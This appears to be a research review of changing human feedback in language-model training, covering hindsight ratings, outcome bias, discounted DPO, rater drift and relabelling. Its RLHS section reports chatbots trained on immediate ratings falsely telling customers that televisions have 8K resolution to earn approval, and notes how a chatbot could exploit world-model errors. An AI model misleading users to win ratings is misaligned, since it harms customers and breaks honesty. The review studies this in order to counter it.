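That is a poor result, because picking one of the two original labels at random would be right half the time when the experts had settled on one of them. The researchers counted unresolved debates as wrong. If we exclude them, the models matched the experts in about 59% of cases without profiles and 53% with them. The experts may also sometimes have settled on a third label, which would make random picking less accurate. Even so, the simulation recovered little of what the experts' conversation had added.

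Debate did worse when the models also had to supply the first labels. GPT-4o labelled 825 messages twice, imitating a different expert each time, and the two sets of labels differed on 110 messages. After debate, the models agreed on 100 of these, but only 21.8% of the 110 ended up with the label the experts had agreed on.

Asking the experts themselves for reasons worked much better. He and colleagues had each expert label 60 difficult messages alone and explain every choice, which took just under three hours. A language model used the explanations to rewrite an early version of the project's labelling guide. Six other models then labelled 4,032 messages with the new guide, and their combined answers matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time. The match was 57.8% with the guide the experts had written over six months of weekly discussions.

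Written reasons may therefore preserve much of what a discussion produces, in a form that models can use. But the experts wrote these explanations after the six months of discussion, which had probably shaped the reasons they gave. The experiment doesn't show that two experts who had never spoken could have produced an equally good guide in three hours.

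## Judging before and after the consequences are known

Hindsight feedback is a rating that someone gives after seeing what an output led to, or would have led to. For example, a traveller who asks an AI system to recommend a hotel can rate the answer straight away or after her stay, when she knows whether the room was quiet. The later rating draws on more information, but it also reflects luck, because even a good hotel can have a noisy night. A developer who always trains on the later rating instead of the first will correct some mistakes, but will also mark down good advice that turned out badly by chance.

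### A forecast the system can distort

People who rate advice before acting on it have to predict how it will turn out, often based mainly on the advice itself. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on such ratings therefore rewards a system for making people too optimistic. For example, a shop's chatbot can earn a high rating by claiming that a television has a feature it lacks, because the customer gives the rating before finding out.

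They call the customer's forecast the foresight value of the conversation. In slightly simplified notation,

$$V_{\text{fore}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and $s$ is the state of the world, such as which features the televisions really have. The function $b(\cdot \mid z)$ gives the probability she assigns to each possible state. $EU(s,z)$ is the total reward she can expect if the world is in state $s$ and she acts on her state of mind $z$. The hindsight value takes the probabilities from somewhere else:

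$$V_{\text{hind}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z^W)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

$P^W$ comes from a world model, which predicts what would happen based on the information $z^W$. The customer's state of mind still matters because it determines what she buys. A lie can therefore change what she buys, but not how much a given purchase turns out to be worth.

In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told her two of them did. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. If the lie makes her 95% sure the television is suitable, its foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, but its hindsight value is −1. The truth is worth 0 by either measure, so it rates below the lie immediately but above it in hindsight.

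To avoid exposing people to real losses, Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome:

1. A customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A world model predicts the outcome without reading the conversation.
3. The rater sees this outcome and then judges the chatbot's service.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these judgements in the usual way.

Liang and colleagues argue that the method tolerates an inaccurate world model, because the chatbot's words cannot influence the model's errors. The chatbot could still exploit existing errors. If the world model always overrated one brand, for example, the chatbot could earn better ratings by steering customers towards it.

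The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after $N$ steps changes the measured difference between two courses of events by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step, and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error could be as large as 3.1 after ten steps but only 0.05 after fifty. A buyer can check a television's resolution on the first day, whereas career advice may take years to prove right or wrong. The researchers then conclude that ratings with enough hindsight come close to ideal ones, but this assumes that raters judge the outcomes they see correctly, apart from random mistakes.

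### Training with simulated customers

In the paper's main experiment, a store offered three products of one kind, such as laptops, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the full details, although these left some features unspecified. The customer required one particular feature and had to ask the chatbot about it. The researchers measured how well she did as follows:

- 0 if she bought nothing;
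- −1 if she bought a product that did not meet her requirement;
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid.

A customer who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when another cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and raters and served as the world model, so no people took part in the training. It compared the service at pairs of stores, and the researchers trained smaller chatbots on 10,000 of these comparisons. The simulated customer compared the stores before learning anything about the outcome in one version, and after learning whether her purchase met her requirement in the other. The table shows the results for one small model, Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

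| Training method | Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied, yet on average they would have been better off buying nothing. Hindsight feedback made the average utility positive, though still low. It also helped when the small chatbot model served as its own, less accurate world model, where utility was 0.12 after reinforcement learning.

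Hindsight feedback can miss a mistake if the customer learns only about the product she bought. One simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models qualified, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with hindsight told her that only the $950 model did. She bought it and found that its racks were adjustable, so she had no reason to complain. Her utility was 0.81, and she had overpaid by $180. To catch this mistake, the rater would need to see the details of the products she turned down. The researchers also tested oracle hindsight, which reveals all this information.

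### What people said before and after buying

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Both chatbots had learned from simulated raters, so the study shows how well they advised people, but not how training on people's own revised ratings would affect a chatbot. Participants received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots and decided whether to buy. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone then rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

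| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users' first ratings were similar for a chatbot that left customers worse off and one that helped them. After learning the outcome, users lowered their ratings of the harmful chatbot by 1.09 points on average, while the average rating of the helpful one barely changed. By the predictability test, a consistent fall like this suggests that the first ratings were too optimistic.

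Participants did not spend their own money or choose their own requirements, so they may have cared less about the result than real shoppers would. In a separate check on the simulated raters, 30 people compared the same two stores in each of ten scenarios. The majority agreed with the language model all ten times, but with only ten scenarios the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 70%.

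### Users asked again two days later

Outside a simulation, a developer has to find out when a user has acted on an answer. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tried to do this with a browser extension called BITE. It prompted people to rate an AI system's answer soon after the conversation and again when they opened a related email, such as a booking confirmation after travel advice.

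Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, more than two thirds of them about homework, and collected both ratings for 71. On average, the second rating came 44 hours after the first.

| Quality | Changed ratings | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 |

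Most changes were unfavourable to the AI system, including all the changes in harmfulness, where a higher score is worse. But these changes may come from very few people. If the 71 pairs of ratings were independent, 29 falls in clarity and no rises would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Yet the paper reports a p-value of 0.068, which is what its statistical test gives when four people all move in the same direction. The researchers probably compared participants' averages, and perhaps only half the participants changed their clarity ratings. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and that was one of five tests.

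The interviews help explain why people revised their ratings. One participant confidently passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to her colleagues. One of them told her the policy had been repealed, and she confirmed this elsewhere. Her later rating should replace the first, because the answer was already wrong when she first rated it. Checking could also raise a rating. Another participant discussed a school project with an AI system, then read several research papers and gave its answer higher scores for relevance and accuracy.

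Not every change in judgement came from learning of a consequence. One participant said the repeated questions made her notice how readily the AI system agreed with her, so the study itself may have made her stricter. The emails also don't prove that anyone had followed the advice, and no comparison group rated answers again without such a prompt. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not measure how the tasks turned out, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people's judgement improved, their expectations changed or they showed hindsight bias.

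### Learning about the system

A bad outcome can also change what a rater expects the system to do next. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Arriving quickly is worth 10, arriving slowly 6, and going over the cliff −100. A rater who puts the risk of a fall at 1% values the cliff road at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 and prefers it. If she then sees the car drift out of its lane and raises her estimate to 5%, the cliff road's value falls to 4.5, and she prefers the longer one.

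Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, build such beliefs into the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\alpha\Big[\sum_A \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t) - \sum_B \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big)$$

Each sum is the total advantage of the actions in one clip, and $\alpha$ measures how reliably the rater picks the clip with the higher total. The policy $\pi_b$ is how the rater believes the system will behave. A rater who changes her mind about $\pi_b$ can therefore reverse her choice between two clips without changing her goals.

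To test this, the researchers showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious. The analysis included 46 people per group and used only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

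People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The experiment compared separate groups, so it did not show anyone revising a judgement. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the groups' goals should have been similar at the start. Written comments suggest that the crash lowered people's opinion of the car, but it might also have changed what they wanted by making safety matter more to them.

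More pessimistic beliefs can make labels worse. In another simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained agents to cross a grid with a cliff, using labels from artificial raters with different beliefs about how often the agents would move at random. Agents that moved at random half the time earned −7.36 points when raters knew this and −8.45 when raters expected no random moves. But agents that never moved at random earned 7.92 when raters knew this and only 3.47 when raters expected random moves half the time. A rater who has just seen a rare crash may become too cautious, and her earlier ratings may then be more useful. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about a system's known limits or regularly showing them how it currently behaves.

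### Good decisions that turn out badly

Knowing the outcome can distort a rater's judgement in two ways. One is hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem to have been more predictable than it was. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 1975 study in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this. He gave people a scenario and asked how likely various outcomes were. He told some of them what had happened and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing, or as other people who did not know would. They gave the actual outcome a higher probability than people who had not been told. A rater who has seen an investment fail might mark down the advice behind it for missing a warning sign that looks obvious only in hindsight.

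Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when you know what the odds were. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with chest pain could have an operation that would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His doctor went ahead. Students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Of the eight students the researchers asked, seven said outcomes should not count, but those seven still gave higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

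People might suspect that a doctor knew more than the description included, so Baron and Hershey also used bets that depended on a fair roulette wheel. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The bet's result affected the ratings even when he took the $200. People rated that choice 15.1 if the bet would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

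*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most participants thought the outcome should count, but even among the 44 who said it shouldn't, the averages were 1.71 and 0.96. Telling raters to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to stop it from affecting their ratings.

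Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and that a series of outcomes can reveal the true odds. The shopping task is an example of the first case, because the chatbot could see the product details and the customer could not. A television without 8K resolution was therefore good evidence that the chatbot had misled her. The task also involved little luck, which makes it a favourable test of hindsight feedback.

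### One outcome or many

Luck matters much more when someone asks whether to apply for a grant. Suppose the grant is worth 15 to her, the work of applying is worth −1, and she has a 20% chance of success. Reply A tells her to apply, and Reply B tells her not to. Applying is worth 0.2 × 15 − 1 = 2 on average and not applying is worth 0, so A is the better advice. A rater who knows the odds chooses A with probability 0.88 under the Bradley–Terry formula.

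She applies and doesn't get the grant. If she now rates the replies by their results, she compares −1 with 0 and chooses A with probability 0.27, although A was sound advice. Four in five applicants will be in her position, while nearly all the successful ones will choose A. The overall share choosing A is

$$0.8 \times 0.27 + 0.2 \times 1 \approx 0.42$$

A reward model fitted to these choices would score A about 0.34 below B. More ratings would not correct this, because each applicant has one vote and those who lose 1 point far outnumber those who gain 14.

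The result is different if the rater sees many outcomes before she chooses. A world model could simulate 100 applications and show her that about 20 succeeded. The average value of applying is again about 2, so she chooses A with probability 0.88. Five simulations would be too few, since there is a 33% chance that all five would fail. The simulated odds must also be roughly right, because applying is not worthwhile if the chance of success is below 1 in 15.

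Liang and colleagues define hindsight value as an average over outcomes, but in their method a rater compares two conversations after seeing one outcome of each. One outcome is enough when luck has little effect. When luck matters more, as with advice about investments or medical treatment, a developer would need to show raters the range of outcomes, or have them value each outcome separately and then average the values.

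When real outcomes are available, a later rating should replace the first if the outcome revealed something that was already true of the answer, such as a missing feature or a repealed policy. If the outcome depended on chance, the first rating may be the better label, and the outcome is more useful for improving the world model's probability estimates. Living through an outcome can also change what a person wants, and then neither rating corrects the other.

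When a treatment fails, a single case often doesn't show whether the advice was bad or the patient was unlucky. A developer can keep the ratings from before and after the outcome was known, along with a record of what the rater learned in between, and compare many people who received similar advice. If the treatment fails for 30% of patients and the answer had put the risk at 5%, the answer was wrong, even for the patients who recovered and rated it highly.

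## How learning methods treat feedback that changes

Suppose a rater compares the same two replies, A and B, once a week for ten weeks. She picks A in the first six weeks and B in the last four. To train on these ten labels, a developer has to turn them into one difference between the rewards of A and B, and each way of doing so assumes something about why she switched.

| Treatment | View behind it | Result |
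|---|---|---|
| Pool all ten labels | Noise | A ahead by 0.41 |
| Give older labels less weight | Preference drift | B ahead by 0.67, if each label counts 0.8 times as much as the next |
| Keep only the last label | Reasoning, if the last label is the considered one | B ahead, with no finite margin |
| Model what she knew and why she switched | Reasoning | Depends on the reason |

Pooling uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, so six votes for A and four for B give A a margin of ln(6/4), or about 0.41. If the developer assumes that the rater picks the wrong reply 20% of the time, the margin rises to 0.69, because some of the votes for B then count as mistakes.

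Pooling also discards the order of the labels, which can be evidence of a change. Six As and four Bs can come in 210 orders, all equally likely if the labels vary at random around a fixed preference. Only two of those orders, about 1%, have all the As before all the Bs or all the Bs before all the As. A single record sorted this way is therefore fairly strong evidence that something changed, although a developer who searched thousands of records would find some by luck.

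### Discounting old labels

Son and colleagues designed non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO) for datasets that developers collect over long periods. It uses the dynamic Bradley–Terry model, in which the reward depends on the date. The developer wants the reward at the present time $T$, but every label comes from an earlier time. NS-DPO fits a single reward for time $T$, without trying to reconstruct how the reward changed before then. It gives a label from time $t$ the weight $\gamma^{T-t-1}$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The newest labels therefore have weight 1, and the weight is multiplied by $\gamma$ for each step further back in time.

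With $\gamma = 0.8$, the rater's four votes for B have weights of 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, which add up to 2.95. The weights of her six older votes for A add up to 1.51. The best-fitting difference is the logarithm of the ratio of these totals, so B is ahead by ln(2.95/1.51), or about 0.67.

As in ordinary DPO, the language model's own probabilities then take the place of the reward. If label $i$ records that the rater preferred output $a_i$ to $a_i'$ for prompt $x_i$ at time $t_i$, the loss is

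$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \gamma^{T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid x_i)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_i' \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i' \mid x_i)}\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the language model. At $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. The method needs no extra computation, only a date for every label.

The outcome can depend on $\gamma$. In the rater's record, B is ahead when $\gamma$ is below about 0.92, and A is ahead when it is higher. At 0.95, which Son and colleagues used in several of their language-model experiments, A would be ahead by 0.15.

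A smaller $\gamma$ reduces the influence of outdated labels but makes the estimate noisier, even when nothing has changed. With equal weights, the estimate keeps getting more precise as labels are added. With discounting, however long the record, the estimate is only about as precise as one from $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ equally weighted labels, which is 9 labels at $\gamma = 0.8$ and 39 at 0.95.

### What the guarantee depends on

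Son and colleagues analyse this trade-off through regret, which measures how much more reward the best policy for time $T$ would earn than the one NS-DPO finds. They show that, with high probability, regret is at most of the order of

$$d\, B_T^{1/2}\, n^{-1/4}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $n$ is the number of labels, $d$ is the number of parameters in the policy, and $B_T$ is a limit on how far the ideal parameters moved in total while the developer was collecting the data. Four times as much drift doubles the bound, and halving it again takes sixteen times as many labels.

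More data tightens the bound only if raters' preferences settle enough for their total drift, $B_T$, to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of labels, $n$. The analysis assumes a steady supply of labels at every time step, so $n$ grows with time. If preferences keep changing at a constant rate, $B_T$ grows as fast as $n$, and the bound gets worse as labels accumulate.

The proof also assumes a simplified kind of policy, starting outputs varied enough to reveal what raters like, and a known value for $B_T$. The developer uses that value to set

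$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}}$$

In the paper's synthetic experiment, with eight parameters and a total drift of about 3.14 over 100 steps, this formula gives 0.94. A developer with real raters would have to guess $B_T$. A rough guess may be good enough, since accuracy in that experiment stayed above 80% for every $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 0.97.

### Simulated drift

Son and colleagues then trained the language model Llama-2-7B on three datasets in which the labels changed over 100 time steps. In one, the labels moved gradually from Americans' survey answers to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final opinions more than 60% of the time, compared with around 55% for methods that ignored dates. Adding the time step to the prompt and training with ordinary DPO hardly helped.

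In another dataset, the labels came from one reward model up to step 51, 66 or 81 and from a different one afterwards. The third dataset switched between a helpfulness score and a safety score. NS-DPO's lead over the methods that ignored dates reached about 20 percentage points when the switch came late and reversed nearly all the labels. NS-DPO did about as well as ordinary DPO when there was no switch, and the two were also close when the switch reversed 70% of the labels or fewer. However, NS-DPO still led at 70% on the helpfulness and safety data when the switch came late.

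In all of these datasets, the researchers created the drift by replacing one source of labels with another, not by recording raters who changed their minds. The results therefore show that discounting works when preferences change in this way, but not that real preferences change like this. The changes were also large. For the opinion data, the researchers kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points.

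The experiments on helpfulness and safety used the date of the switch to set $\gamma$, so that labels from before it had a weight of about 1% or less. A developer would not normally know that date. The tests also scored each method by how well it predicted the newest labels, which are correct by construction in a simulation. If a rater was tired or misled when giving the last four labels, a method that predicted them well would be worse.

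### Windows, restarts and duelling bandits

A sliding window keeps the most recent labels, counts them equally and ignores the rest. For the rater's record, a window of five labels puts B ahead by ln 4, or 1.39, a window of eight gives a tie, and a window of ten puts A ahead again. In the synthetic experiment by Son and colleagues, a window covering the last 33 steps, during which preferences no longer changed, eventually did about as well as discounting. Longer windows included conflicting labels, and a window of ten steps slowed training.

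Restarting discards everything learned so far. It suits sudden changes, such as a new set of guidelines, if the developer restarts at the right time. When changes are gradual, there is no obvious time to restart.

Researchers have studied these techniques mostly in bandit problems, in which a system repeatedly picks from a set of options and learns from the results. In a duelling bandit problem, the system picks two options each round and learns only which one a person prefers. In *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gupta (2021) let the preferences change between rounds and compare the system with one that always picks the option people currently like best.

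*ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives an example of why the benchmark has to change when people's preferences do. Suppose people always prefer the first of two options for 500 rounds, then always prefer the second for the next 500. A system that shows only the first option does as well as any fixed choice, so a fixed benchmark reveals no problem. Measured against the current favourite, the system loses half a point in each of the last 500 rounds, or 250 points in all.

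Saha and Gupta's algorithm gives more weight to options that win, but every round it moves a little weight back to all the others, so an option that has lost favour can recover. With $K$ options, $T$ rounds and $S$ periods of stable preference, its total loss is of the order of $\sqrt{SKT}$ if the developer knows $S$ in advance, and $S\sqrt{KT}$ otherwise. With 25 periods, the guaranteed limit on loss is five times higher if the developer doesn't know $S$.

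ANACONDA doesn't require advance knowledge of how often preferences will change. It drops options that lose too often, brings them back at random times for another trial, and restarts when no good option is left. Its guarantee depends only on how often the best option changes, so it isn't affected if people keep reversing their ranking of two poor options while a third beats both.

Both algorithms need continuing feedback from people, so they suit a deployed product better than a finished dataset. ANACONDA assumes that some option beats every other in each round, while Saha and Gupta's algorithm allows any pattern of preferences. Both use the preferences of each round as the standard for that round, like the real-time standard in Dynamic Reward MDPs, so they would adapt to a rater who had come to prefer flattery as readily as to one who had found a mistake.

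*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward model that adapts without retraining. The model takes example comparisons as part of its input and infers the current reward from them. The developer still has to choose which comparisons to include, because the model should infer that A is better from the rater's first six labels, but that B is better from her last four.

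### Do real raters drift?

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the missing evidence from people. In a larger version of the earlier kidney study, 404 participants completed at least three sessions of 60 choices between patients, over up to two weeks. On average they changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Son and colleagues simulated sudden switches that reversed at least half of the labels, so their results don't show whether discounting would help with changes as small as these. Changes over several years could be larger.

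The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session. They divided participants by how steadily they answered the repeated pairs and by how closely their session models matched. For the 153 participants who were unsteady on both measures, a model trained on their own choices made errors 16 percentage points more often than for the 147 who were steady on both. That gap alone is not evidence of drift, because unsteady answers are harder to predict whatever the cause.

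Keswani and colleagues trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the unsteady participants, errors became more frequent as the test session got further from the training session in three of four cases. Noise at a constant rate would not produce this increase. But participants who became more careless from one session to the next could produce it without any change in what they valued.

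Many of the steadier participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have been tired and taken a shortcut, in which case their early answers are the better guide, or they may have worked out which facts mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that reweighting suits legitimate changes and noise-tolerant methods suit arbitrary ones, but that choices alone do not show which kind of change occurred.

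### When to replace old labels

Keeping only the final label discards the earlier ones entirely, while a discount only reduces their weight. With a single vote for B, the loss keeps falling as B's lead grows, so the best-fitting lead is infinite. Son and colleagues add a penalty on large parameters to their analysis for this reason. If $m$ is B's lead and the penalty is $\lambda m^2/2$, the best lead is about 1.6 when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and 3.4 when $\lambda$ is 0.01. The size of the lead then depends on the developer's choice of penalty and does not measure how strongly the rater prefers B.

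If revisions are noise, the last label is also no more likely to be right than the earlier ones, and a majority vote of all the labels would be more accurate. Replacing earlier labels with later ones makes sense when the developer has reason to think the later judgement was better informed, as in RLHS, where raters give their ratings after seeing an outcome.

For the rater who switched after six weeks, the right treatment depends on what happened in between.

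| What happened | Treatment | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| She found a serious error that had been in A all along | Replace the first six labels | B |
| Her taste in prose changed | Discount or drop the first six | B |
| New guidelines put truthfulness above helpfulness | Keep each set under its own guidelines | A under the old ones, B under the new |
| She followed A's advice and had bad luck | Keep the first six | A |
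| She began rating at the end of long shifts | Give the last four less weight | A |
| An assistant that chose its side by coin toss argued for B | Keep the first six | A |

A developer who records why a rater changed her mind can often keep all ten labels without contradiction. Suppose the error in A was a dead link. The reward model could receive an extra input indicating whether the rater knew the link was dead. It would learn from her first six labels what she picks when she doesn't know, and from her last four what she picks when she does. When scoring new outputs, the developer would set the input to "knew" so that the model scores them as the informed rater would. Doing this for every reason is impractical, but a few common ones, such as broken links and changed guidelines, might cover many cases.

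### When accuracy changes over time

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) study a different kind of change, in which the right answer stays fixed but the expert gets better or worse at finding it. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning.

A system that learns to defer either answers a case itself or passes it to a human expert. It should pass on case $x$ when

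$$P_t(m_t = y \mid x) \ge \max_{y'} P(y' \mid x)$$

The left side is the chance that the expert's answer $m_t$ matches the true answer $y$ at time $t$, and the right side is the system's confidence in its own best answer. Earlier systems mostly treated the expert's accuracy as constant. Mou and colleagues use a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next, to track time and whether the expert got recent cases right.

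The researchers tested the method on image labelling, using simulated experts that copied how three real annotators' accuracy changed during a session. The combined system's accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7% for the annotator with the largest gain, and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the one with the smallest. Replaying the annotators' actual answers produced similar gains, although the smallest could have been due to chance. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, so most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of decline in advance. The method also improved results on chest X-rays and hateful tweets, but those experts were entirely simulated, and the researchers had exaggerated the radiologist's decline.

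The approach needs a true answer to check the expert against. A rater who adopted a better standard would start to disagree with the old answer key, and the system would treat her as less reliable. It could still help with the factual side of rating. A developer could hide pairs in which one reply contains a planted error throughout a shift and measure how often raters miss it. If they miss more towards the end, the developer can weaken the link between reward and choice for late labels:

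$$P_t(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(k_t\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big)$$

If $k_t$ is 1 for the rater's first six labels and 0.25 for her last four, the best fit puts A ahead by about 2.1. Discounting older labels would instead have given the most weight to the last four, which she made when she was tired.

### Response times

A label does not show whether the rater found the choice easy. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, recover some of this information from how long she took. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for the two options builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold $b$ on one side or the other. The "drift" $v$ is the steady pull towards one option during a single decision and has nothing to do with preferences changing over months. It equals the difference in value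 between the options, so strong preferences tend to produce fast answers. If we ignore the times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(2bv)$$

The researchers mainly aim to average over people who disagree. Suppose 70% of raters value A above B by 1 point, and 30% value B above A by 3. On average, B is ahead by 0.2 points. But with $b = 0.5$, A wins about 53% of comparisons, so a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks A higher. Response times can correct this, because the minority has a stronger preference and so answers faster. The method works even if each anonymous rater contributes only one choice.

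A single response time is weak evidence of how strong a rater's preference is. With a threshold of 1, the model implies that an even choice takes 1 unit of time on average and a choice that goes the same way 95% of the time takes about 0.6, but individual times for the even choice have a standard deviation of about 0.8. The method also assumes that all raters share the same threshold, so a cautious rater with a strong preference could look like a quick rater with a weak one. For long outputs, much of the recorded time will be reading time, which the developer has to separate out. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on choices between rewards at different dates, not on language-model outputs. They report that standard preference datasets do not yet record response times.

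Slow answers can also be careful ones, so the method conflicts with proposals to give more weight to judgements that raters have thought about for longer. The kidney data are weak evidence that slowness indicates a close call, since participants who took longer were a little less stable. But a rater who spends ten minutes checking a proof may be certain of her answer.

### Training raters to fit the model

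In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) change how people answer rather than how the system learns from the answers. Their participants compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle, which lost a point for each move and gained 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Someone can judge such a route by the points it collected or by the quality of its decisions. These can differ, as when someone wins the lottery even though buying a ticket is usually a bad decision. A rater who judges by results one day and by decisions the next will seem to have revised her judgement although her values are the same.

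The researchers tried to move people towards one standard or the other and compared them with a control group.

| Intervention | Standard | People per group | Answers fitted the standard better | Learned reward improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each route's score on the standard | Points | 39–42 | Yes | Yes |
| | Decisions | 42–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people the standard | Points | 10 | Yes | No |
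| | Decisions | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game and testing in another | Points | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| | Decisions | 10 | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Points | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| | Decisions | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Rewording the question is the easiest option. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", and the other groups were asked about "immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". In a follow-up game that involved chance, a question meant to focus people on expected results instead moved their answers significantly towards judging decisions. Developers would therefore need to test a new wording before relying on it.

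The researchers could check the learned rewards because they had told participants what everything was worth. Nobody has those values for real ratings, and training could make raters more consistent simply by teaching them to repeat the designers' rule. That is useful when a developer wants raters to extend the designers' judgement, but it defeats the purpose of asking raters for their own. Most language model training also concerns single replies, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the different standards largely coincide for these. Their interventions should matter more for agents that carry out long tasks.

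### Recording and relabelling

All methods that treat old and new labels differently need more information than a list of choices provides. At a minimum, a developer would store the date, an anonymous code for the rater, the version of the guidelines and the version of the model that produced the outputs. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also argue for collecting ratings repeatedly, because ratings that people give during an interaction train systems to win immediate approval.

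Hidden repeats can guide the choice of $\gamma$. If raters agree with their earlier answers 80% of the time after a day and still 80% of the time after six months, there is little reason to discount older feedback. If agreement falls to 65%, something has changed, and the developer can ask some of the raters who switched why they changed their answers. Unchanged anchor items can similarly show whether average scores have shifted.

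When guidelines change, a developer can relabel a sample before deciding whether to relabel everything. Suppose raters rejudge 300 old pairs under the new guidelines and 27% of the labels flip. Some would have flipped anyway, so for comparison the developer also needs raters to rejudge another 300 old pairs under the old guidelines. If 20% of those flip, the new guidelines account for about 7 points, with a plausible range of roughly 0 to 14. The developer might then relabel only the kinds of request that the change covers, where the effect should be much larger.

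Published accounts do not always include enough information for outsiders to judge how much relabelling a dataset needs. Ouyang and colleagues disclosed that the instructions for InstructGPT changed during the project and that most comparisons had a single label, but not how many of the early labels would change under the final instructions. A developer could estimate this by relabelling a sample of early comparisons, then publish the share of labels that changed and keep the old labels beside the new ones so that others can compare them.
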